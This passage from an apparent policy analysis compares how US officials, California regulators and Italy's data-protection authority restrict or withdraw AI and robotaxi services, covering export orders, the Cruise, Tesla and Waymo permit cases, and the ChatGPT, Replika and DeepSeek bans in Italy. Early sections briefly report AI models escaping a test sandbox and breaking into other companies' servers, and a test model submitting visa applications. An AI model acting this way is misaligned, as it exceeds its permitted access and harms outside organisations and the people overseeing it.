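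In July, OpenAI disclosed a worse case of models exceeding their instructions. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed environment during cybersecurity testing and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A review of GPT-5.6's public safeguards would not necessarily have revealed a weakness in OpenAI's testing environment, so a developer can satisfy officials about a product and still run dangerous tests.

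### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Google announced its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and restricted access to it from the start. It volunteered to give the US government access first, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Slovenian site 24ur. A group of trusted cyber defenders also received the model. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google would widen access only after finishing its tests with US agencies and these partners.

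Google's action looks like what OpenAI did in June, but Google seems to have planned for it. The June order may have contributed. However, Google had signed its testing agreement in May, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had signed a safety pledge at the White House the day before the announcement. Anthropic had also limited the first Mythos model to selected organisations in April, before any official had withdrawn anything.

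Google's list of safeguards gives a further clue. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* names four areas that the company wanted to strengthen before general release:

- defences against misuse
- defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads
- monitoring for misaligned behaviour by the model itself
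- the sandbox, or sealed environment, in which the model runs

The last two address what went wrong at OpenAI in July much more directly than what went wrong with Fable 5. Google also planned to give trusted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, so it had not concluded from the events of June that a powerful model must always refuse cyber work.

Google and Microsoft took part in work on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which came out of the June dispute. But Anthropic was the one promoting the scale and needed it most. The scale is a draft, and its existence does not show that Google or Microsoft changed how they test.

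The evidence on Microsoft, xAI and Meta consists mostly of signatures and statements. Microsoft and xAI had agreed to government testing before June, but Meta had not. Tom's Hardware nevertheless described the May agreements as covering every major US frontier lab. The evidence does not show that any of the three companies consulted officials more, or built stronger safeguards, because of the order against Anthropic.

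Their leaders' public positions are easier to trace. In an essay during the summer, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves under government supervision. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the idea. Companies facing unpredictable orders might well prefer a body with written rules that they could help shape. But they might also want to forestall stricter legislation, so the endorsements are weak evidence that the order deterred them.

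### From a voluntary framework to an open threat

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for, but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

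Companies that take part in the government's voluntary process presumably know more about it than the public does. Google described its arrangement for Argon as part of that process, so the framework was evidently in use. But a developer outside the process cannot prepare for requirements it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether officials hold two companies to the same standard.

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. The companies promised stronger internal controls and better monitoring. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which leaves open what would happen to a company that broke it. Accounts of who joined differ. Hindustan Times lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while The Next Web's coverage, linked in *Super Intelligence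 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), lists Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon among those who did not sign. If Microsoft stayed out, it did not expect to lose much by doing so, which would count against the idea that every large company went along with the administration.

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took up the accord in October. It told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. It was responding to a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned that delayed notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". At their first formal meeting, on 15 October, they adopted a charter that gave them 120 days to decide how the government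 should handle the technology. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

The following day Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, discussed possible penalties in an interview with The Information. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and his task-force duties include building the system through which labs will report incidents. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and said that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he offered Anthropic as proof, saying that the company had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

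The official's timing is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports, in which Lutnick's letter arrived more than four hours after officials set their deadline, unless he was counting from a later refusal. The discrepancy matters less for deterrence than how he used the case. Anthropic may have doubted in June that the government would really apply export controls to a chatbot, but by October the official could cite the order when he wanted the whole industry to believe him.

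But he made the penalty depend on cooperation, and a company can cooperate without making its models safer, for example by reporting every incident promptly while leaving its test environments as leaky as before. A company could also lose its product for refusing a request, even if it had sound technical reasons to refuse.

Michael seemed to recognise that companies needed more guidance. On 4 November he promised that the task force would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He said the aim was to give the public confidence in the companies, because otherwise Congress might write rules that killed the industry. The list does not appear to have come out by early December. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November,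 which gave developers another enforcer to consider before they had the promised list. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this task force will coordinate investigations and develop guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance measures.

### What the critics object to

The administration's case is based on national security and the need for speed. Its officials want to find out what a powerful model can do before an enemy does, and Michael said the public could count on the president "to act with urgency" if a real problem arose. No existing statute provides a tested procedure for stopping a dangerous model, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create one. If an administration waited for Congress, the danger might spread in the meantime.

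Conner thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. But he objects to officials doing so without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy, under a president with a record of punishing opponents. Officials could hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

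The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion, regarding Michael's statement as possible jawboning, in which officials use informal pressure to get private companies to do what the officials have no clear power to order. No published threshold defines when a company has failed to cooperate, and no agency is clearly responsible for deciding. A future administration could call a model dangerous when it actually objected to the model being "too woke" or spreading misinformation.

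A developer can still bring constitutional claims when the government gives no reasons, and Anthropic has won one against the Pentagon, so Cato's further argument that a company cannot go to court in that situation goes too far. But secrecy does make such claims harder to prove. It also makes the punishment less useful as a deterrent, because other developers cannot tell which of their own practices to change if they do not know why officials punished Anthropic.

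### The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July seems more serious than the Fable 5 jailbreak, because OpenAI's models broke into another company, whereas Amazon's researchers had shown in June that someone might misuse a model. Yet officials took Anthropic's products off the market and are not publicly known to have done the same with OpenAI's. Cato cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI over the break-in, but an investigation leaves the product on sale.

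Comparing similar incidents suggests that officials did not enforce the rules selectively in OpenAI's favour. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during the company's own cybersecurity tests in 2026. Officials apparently issued no export order over those break-ins either. Even after the visa applications, they demanded prompt reporting from the whole industry. European officials have asked both companies about the same kind of incident.

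An export order would also have been a poor remedy for the break-ins, because it limits who may use a model, and the break-ins started inside the developers' own tests. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 from customers would not have fixed OpenAI's test environment, though it would have given the company a strong reason to fix it quickly.

A fairer test of selectivity is how officials treated models of similar ability. They left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale even though, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The administration said that only a model at the level of Mythos threatened national security. That claim could be checked against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI reported was competitive with the first Mythos model on a software exploitation benchmark while producing only about a third as much text. Officials restricted Sol too. Axios concluded that Anthropic was no longer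 being singled out, and the facts support the administration on this point.

The remaining difference is that OpenAI received a request before launch, which it agreed to, while Anthropic received an order after launch. On 12 June Amodei did not agree to withdraw his models, and officials still cite this as the reason for what followed. The contrast would encourage other developers to agree early, but they could not work out from this alone how secure a model has to be.

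### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Other developers had seen officials punish Anthropic once before, in March, when the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds. It fell short of full licence withdrawal because Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else. But Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also gave the government six months to phase out Anthropic's tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

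Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job of running CAISI after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Developers preparing models for CAISI's review could see that relations with the White House mattered there too.

OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Conner presents this as an earlier case of OpenAI learning from its rival's punishment. That may be right, but companies seldom negotiate such a contract in a day, so OpenAI had probably already been talking to the Pentagon. OpenAI also stood to gain the business that Anthropic was losing. Punishing one firm can reward its competitors, who may cooperate as much for the money as from fear.

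A court in California has since ruled for Anthropic, and an appeals court has ruled against it. The majority in the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

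The California ruling gives other developers some protection if they criticise the government. The appeals ruling should worry them more, because OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, can alter the models they run for customers. They need this control to repair a faulty safeguard or cut off an attacker. A developer that treated the appeals ruling as guidance on safety might conclude that it should give up this control, even though it is one of its main safety tools.

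Other developers still criticise the government in public. OpenAI said that the government's access process should not become the long-term default, and Altman complained about officials choosing his customers, yet Commerce cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks. The government seems to punish refusal rather than criticism. A company that refuses and later complies may not recover everything it lost. By October Anthropic had long since changed its safeguards to the Commerce Department's satisfaction and had Fable 5 back on sale, but Michael said that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

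## Driverless-car permits in California

Driverless-car companies are AI developers that hold permits, and California has written rules for withdrawing them. State officials suspended Cruise's permits in 2023, threatened Tesla's licences in 2025 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. They published their reasons each time, so outsiders can compare what a firm did wrong with what it changed afterwards.

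A company that wants to sell driverless rides needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV judges how safely the cars drive within a defined area, while the CPUC reviews a plan for protecting passengers from dangers such as a hostile person outside the car.

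### Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video Cruise showed them ended at the first stop, and the company did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. A CPUC staff member stated in a sworn declaration that they asked Cruise for information and video on 5 October, that they received footage of the second movement on 19 October,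 and that Cruise had not offered to share it before then.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. Cruise could demand a hearing within 60 days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, though the department had told Cruise the steps required to apply for reinstatement. Anthropic was given no such steps with the export order of June 2026.

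Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled all its cars, and it paid the pedestrian $8 million, as SFist (2024) reported. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other senior managers in December.

The CPUC opened its own case and, in an order, accused Cruise of giving it incomplete information and making misleading public comments about their dealings. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. In a later ruling, the CPUC asked why the company should not pay $112,500, the daily maximum of $7,500 multiplied by the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission accepted it on 20 June 2024. Cruise also agreed to report its California collisions to the CPUC and the federal road-safety regulator, according to Claims Journal (2024), and said it had improved its "leadership, processes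 and culture". The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's passenger permit would remain suspended, with no date for its return.

Later that year Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case brought by the Justice Department, both over incomplete or false reports of the same crash. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

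The suspension probably contributed to GM's decision, since Cruise had gone more than a year without driverless revenue while Waymo expanded. But GM had already spent billions of dollars on Cruise and might have made the same decision anyway. The closure also limits what anyone can learn about specific deterrence. Cruise replaced its leaders, changed its software and accepted new reporting duties, which all suggest that the penalty worked, but it never again ran a driverless service that could test those changes.

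### The driving and the missing footage

The DMV cited both unsafe driving and a failure to disclose. Of the four regulations it listed, one covered the cars' performance and another the misrepresentation of safety information. The other two came from the testing rules. The DMV used one to argue that the car's second movement showed a danger to the public, and the other to argue that Cruise's omission was itself a danger, because officials could not judge the cars' safety in time without the facts.

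The timing doesn't show which of the two grounds prompted the DMV to act. It acted 11 days after it received the full video, which seems slow if the footage alone revealed an urgent danger, but the department may have needed those days to analyse it. The fines are easier to interpret, because all three penalised Cruise for what it had told officials or left out, not for how the car drove.

There is also some dispute about how deliberate the omission was. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators but that poor internet connections had interfered. The firm still criticised Cruise for relying on the video instead of telling regulators about the dragging, and described an "us versus them" attitude towards them. On this account, Cruise was evasive but had not planned to deceive the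 DMV, although the DMV was no better informed than if it had.

Most likely the driving gave the DMV grounds to act and the missing footage made it act more harshly. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, which it did. The DMV could have asked for something similar in October, but a partial restriction is of little use to a regulator that relies on a company's own reports if it doesn't believe them.

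Another robotaxi company could draw two lessons from the order. The first is to check whether its own cars might move with a person underneath, which is a narrow technical matter. The second is to show regulators the whole video immediately, which costs almost nothing and would have spared Cruise all the fines. The second lesson is much clearer than any that other developers could draw from the order against Anthropic.

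### Tesla and the names of its driving software

The DMV accused Tesla of false advertising. From May 2021 Tesla advertised driver-assistance features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, and described the system as able to make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, although a human had to supervise the car at all times. In November 2023 the department filed accusations against the two licences that allowed Tesla to make cars and sell them in California.

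Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had waited too long, having known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The company also argued that the case violated its right to free speech. The years of delay had given Tesla a legal argument and a reason to doubt that the DMV would act.

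An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla on 20 November. The judge found that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead buyers (quoted in Electrek, 2026), and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

The DMV accepted the findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The department's director, Steve Gordon, told reporters that he was only asking Tesla to do what it had already done "in other markets" (Transport Topics, *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*).

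On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the department filed its accusations but before the judge ruled.

Tesla therefore changed its conduct without losing a day of sales, as a firm will if it believes a threat and can easily comply. It had to stop using one word or lose a month of sales in its largest American market, and it knew exactly which word and by what date. Anthropic had no similarly easy way to comply in June 2026.

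Tesla complied but did not accept that it had done anything wrong. It sued the DMV to overturn the ruling, and ArcaMax reported that the company wanted to regain the right to use both names, so they could return if it wins. In January Tesla dropped Autopilot as a product throughout the United States, which went well beyond what California required. Electrek called this a convenient pivot to Full Self-Driving, and Tesla might have done it even without pressure from the DMV, to sell more of that software.

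The DMV has published no estimate of how the name change affected crashes. A more accurate name could prevent some crashes, because a driver who believes that a car can drive itself may stop watching the road, but the change did not alter the software in existing cars.

Tesla's case differed from Cruise's largely in what each firm had to fix. Tesla could satisfy the DMV by editing its website, while Cruise had to show that its cars could recognise a person trapped underneath and persuade officials to believe the evidence. The law also let the DMV act faster against Cruise. The rules on driverless cars allow it to suspend a permit immediately when necessary for safety, whereas Tesla had a five-day hearing before it faced any penalty. Because of the delay, Tesla sold cars under a misleading name for more than four years after the advertising at issue began.

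### What Waymo and its rivals changed

Cruise's suspension didn't slow the expansion of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, though it may have frightened the company. On 11 January 2024, less than three months after the suspension, the DMV allowed Waymo to deploy driverless cars in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. CPUC staff approved passenger service in the same areas on 1 March. Opponents asked the commissioners to review that decision, but the commissioners upheld it on 20 June, the day they penalised Cruise. Waymo gained permission to operate in more of the Bay Area, including San José, in 2025 and in further parts of northern and southern California in 2026.

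Officials evidently blamed Cruise rather than the industry. Waymo may have agreed, which would have left it little reason to change. It also gained from the suspension, which removed its main rival. By August 2026 Waymo was the only company selling driverless rides in California, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has moved more slowly. In August 2026 it still offered only free rides in San Francisco, though it had begun charging in Las Vegas. This could be caution about California's regulators, but Zoox also needed a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicle before it could sell rides, which it received only on 30 July 2026. Nuro obtained a driverless testing permit in May. Permit holders have continued testing in the state on a large scale, driving more than 9 million test miles in the year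 to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

Tesla has stayed out of the driverless-permit system. It carries paying passengers in the Bay Area with a human in the driver's seat, under the same kind of permit as a limousine company, and so avoids the safety reports and quarterly filings that Waymo must submit. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) describes rides without safety monitors outside California, in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. California keeps a human in Tesla's cars by requiring a permit before a company can run them driverless. The DMV can't use the threat of withdrawal here because Tesla has no driverless permit.

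There is even less evidence on reporting. The clearest new duty to report after the crash was in Cruise's own settlement. A competitor may have privately told its staff to show regulators complete videos, but nobody outside the company would know. Companies' public statements suggest that the industry became no more willing to disclose information in general. In a CPUC proceeding decided on 3 December 2026, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all opposed new disclosure of where and when their cars can operate, saying that the DMV already handled it. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the commissioners expanded the disclosure anyway. This opposition doesn't prove that the companies ignored what happened to Cruise, because a company can be open with a regulator and still object to publishing data that competitors can read.

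### The 2026 rules and Waymo's freeway ban

The whole industry did have to change its practices when the DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before deployment, or 500,000 for heavy trucks
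- a structured safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe
- reports on system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and cannot move
- an answer to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds
- an order to the fleet to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message

Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, and the DMV can use a separate type of notice to demand information.

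Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* attributes these rules to driverless cars that blocked emergency crews and drove into crime scenes. It also describes a car that police in San Bruno stopped for an illegal U-turn but could not ticket because it had no driver. Cruise may have added to the demand for tighter rules, which would have helped the DMV in October 2023, but the rules address problems that several companies had caused.

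The regulations also authorised the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, without suspending the whole permit. The DMV soon used this power against Waymo. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

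Waymo went further than the order required and stopped freeway rides in all its American markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted five such markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Cruise had also responded nationwide to a California order in 2023. A state permit can therefore affect a company's conduct across the country, perhaps because the company doubts its software once a regulator has documented a fault, or because it expects other regulators and injured people's lawyers to read the order.

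Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May over the same problem with construction zones, recalled 3,800 cars in June and resumed the rides in July. By then Waymo knew what had happened to Cruise, and the DMV says that a restriction was already in place before the November incidents. The company had strong reasons to fix the problem and evidently believed it had. The threat of losing a permit can make a developer try harder to fix a fault, but the developer may still fail to find a technical solution.

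### Size and political weight

Cruise received the harshest penalty and was probably the easiest of the three to stop. GM funded it, but few Californians depended on its cars, and San Francisco's officials wanted tighter limits. On the day of the suspension, the city attorney, David Chiu, applauded the DMV and again urged the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). But that approval also covered Waymo, which kept its permits, so the city's opposition can't explain why the DMV treated the two companies differently.

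Tesla had much more at stake in the state, and so did the people who depended on it. Suspending its manufacturing licence could have idled its Fremont factory and hurt workers who had no part in the advertising. The DMV said it did not intend to halt production there, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*. That dependence is a plausible reason for sparing the factory, though the DMV could also have reasoned that an offence committed in selling cars called for a penalty on sales. The remaining threat to the dealer licence was enough to make Tesla change the name.

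Waymo has the most riders and the best-organised supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that it runs more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone. When Waymo asked the CPUC to approve its latest expansion, 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, groups representing blind people and several chambers of commerce. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee filed the only two protests. CPUC staff dismissed both because they raised policy questions that such a review cannot consider, and approved the expansion on 14 August 2026. Waymo's popularity did not stop the DMV from imposing the freeway ban less than three months later. It may have helped Waymo keep its service on ordinary streets, which most of the letter writers would miss if it ended.

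These three cases don't show that larger firms get milder treatment. The smallest firm was also the only one that regulators accused of hiding evidence about a crash, and the DMV had explicit power to impose partial restrictions by the time Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. A better test would need a large company that hid similar evidence.

Companies can also use their political influence to change the rules rather than to fight a single penalty. Opponents of driverless vehicles have also tried to change the rules, with little success. A bill to let cities regulate robotaxis died in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the same year, according to R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*. In August 2026 the DMV issued its first truck-testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed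 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

In December 2026, the CPUC partly agreed to a request from Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to restore a passenger permit automatically once the DMV lifted the suspension that had caused its loss. The commissioners made an exception for passenger-safety problems within their own jurisdiction. A future company in Cruise's position could therefore return to business sooner after satisfying the DMV. It is unclear whether the exception would let the CPUC keep a permit suspended because the company had withheld a video from it.

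## Orders to block or withdraw AI services outside the United States

An AI company can respond to a foreign regulator's threat by leaving the country instead of changing its product. This kind of market exit protects people there from the product's faults but does nothing for users elsewhere. Waymo has cars and depots in California and would lose heavily by leaving, whereas a chatbot company can leave Italy in an afternoon by blocking Italian internet addresses, and can return just as quickly. A regulator that wants the company to make its product safer instead of withdrawing it has to offer terms for returning that the company thinks are worth accepting.

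### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of paying customers' card numbers. Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company immediately told the Garante it was willing to cooperate.

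The leak prompted the investigation, but the Garante had broader complaints. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although it said the service was for people over 13.

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante set nine conditions, published in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get its Italian service back:

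- publish a notice explaining how it trains models on personal data
- show users that notice before they register
- let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training
- let users opt out of training if it cited its own "legitimate interest" instead
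- ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done all this, and Italians regained access the same day, four weeks after the order. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI published the notices, added the forms, turned away new users who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. It made the least progress on correcting false information. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to do this and that people could send in requests in the meantime.

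Some of the changes reached people outside Italy. The Garante had asked for the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its objection form throughout the EU, as Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported. The opt-out covered non-users across Europe, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Italy's Data Protection Agency Lifts Ban on ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI also gave some of the new information to users outside Europe, according to a Garante statement carried by ANSA (2023). OpenAI had good reason to go further than the order required, since any other EU country could have issued a similar order under the same law.

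This is strong evidence of specific deterrence. OpenAI made these changes only after the order, within weeks, following a list of required actions and deadlines. But most of the changes concerned privacy and disclosure. The age check relied on whatever date of birth a child typed in, and the model could still invent facts about people.

OpenAI was less careful about the two conditions that were due after its service returned. One was a publicity campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance with the Garante. OpenAI ran newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer without that agreement, and the Garante objected three days later. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, which the Garante said fell below its expectations. The other was a reliable way to verify age, due to start by 30 September. On 29 September OpenAI told the Garante that it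 had chosen the company Yoti, which would check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie.

The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent action, but in November 2024 it instead fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It cited the unreported leak, the lack of a legal basis for training, the inadequate notices, the missing age checks and OpenAI's failure to run the earlier campaign.

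A court in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The GDPR assigns a case that affects several EU countries to the authority where the company has its main European establishment, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the unfinished case to Dublin. Other national authorities had sent theirs, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026).

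The temporary ban produced results in four weeks, while the fine took 19 months to impose and then failed in court. OpenAI could fight the fine at little cost, because the court suspended it in return for a financial guarantee. If OpenAI had fought the ban, it would have lost Italian customers in the meantime.

The ruling makes a repeat of the ban less likely for companies with a recognised base in the EU, since their home regulator now takes the lead. Another ban is still possible because Article 66 of the GDPR lets any national authority impose emergency measures in its own territory for up to three months.

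The Garante's order applied only to OpenAI, but Google soon delayed a competing product. In May 2023, Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries, none of them in the EU. It planned to launch there in June but waited until July, after Ireland's regulator complained that it had received too little information about privacy. Google added some transparency measures and user controls before the launch. The order against OpenAI may have made Google more cautious, but the Irish regulator's complaint explains the delay more directly. Meta also postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024, after the same regulator asked it to pause training on Europeans' posts. A delay improves safety only if the developer uses the time to make the product safer, and of these two delays, only Google's came with known changes to the product.

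### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same power two months earlier against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Its American developer, Luka, said the service was for adults but did not check users' ages. The Garante was concerned about what the chatbot might say to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It issued its order on 2 February 2023, and Luka blocked access from Italy.

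According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka asked the Garante twice that spring to lift the ban, then attended a hearing. On 22 June the authority agreed to suspend the ban, subject to six conditions. Luka replied in July that it had met them all. It had added an age question to every registration page and a 24-hour wait to stop a rejected child from typing an earlier birth year. If a user mentioned being under 18 in conversation, the service would ask for their age again. Users could also flag inappropriate replies.

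Luka had already stopped offering new users sexual conversations, and it promised that the Italian version would have none. These changes had more to do with safety than OpenAI's did, because they affected what the chatbot would say and to whom.

Luka's fixes did not work as well as its letters suggested. When the Garante fined the company €5 million in 2025, it said the age-verification system then in use was still deficient in several respects, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025). Luka appealed. A ban can give a developer a strong reason to tell a regulator it has fixed a problem, but the regulator still has to test the fix.

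Luka also waited more than four months for its list of conditions, while OpenAI got one in 12 days. The Garante's worries about Replika were harder to resolve, and Luka took longer to offer a complete plan. ChatGPT's popularity may also have contributed, since many more Italians would have noticed its absence.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took the opposite approach. On 28 January 2025, days after its R1 model became a worldwide success, the Garante asked how the company used personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to and had removed its app from Italian app stores. It also denied that the GDPR applied to it.

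In Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), Italy's data protection authority found that people in Italy could still reach DeepSeek through its website after the company withdrew its app, and that existing users could log in. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately and made the ban permanent. Its reasons included a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU. DeepSeek had not promised to fix any of these problems when it withdrew the app.

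The exit was also incomplete because DeepSeek gives away R1's weights. Despite the order and the missing app, anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it, or use it through another company.

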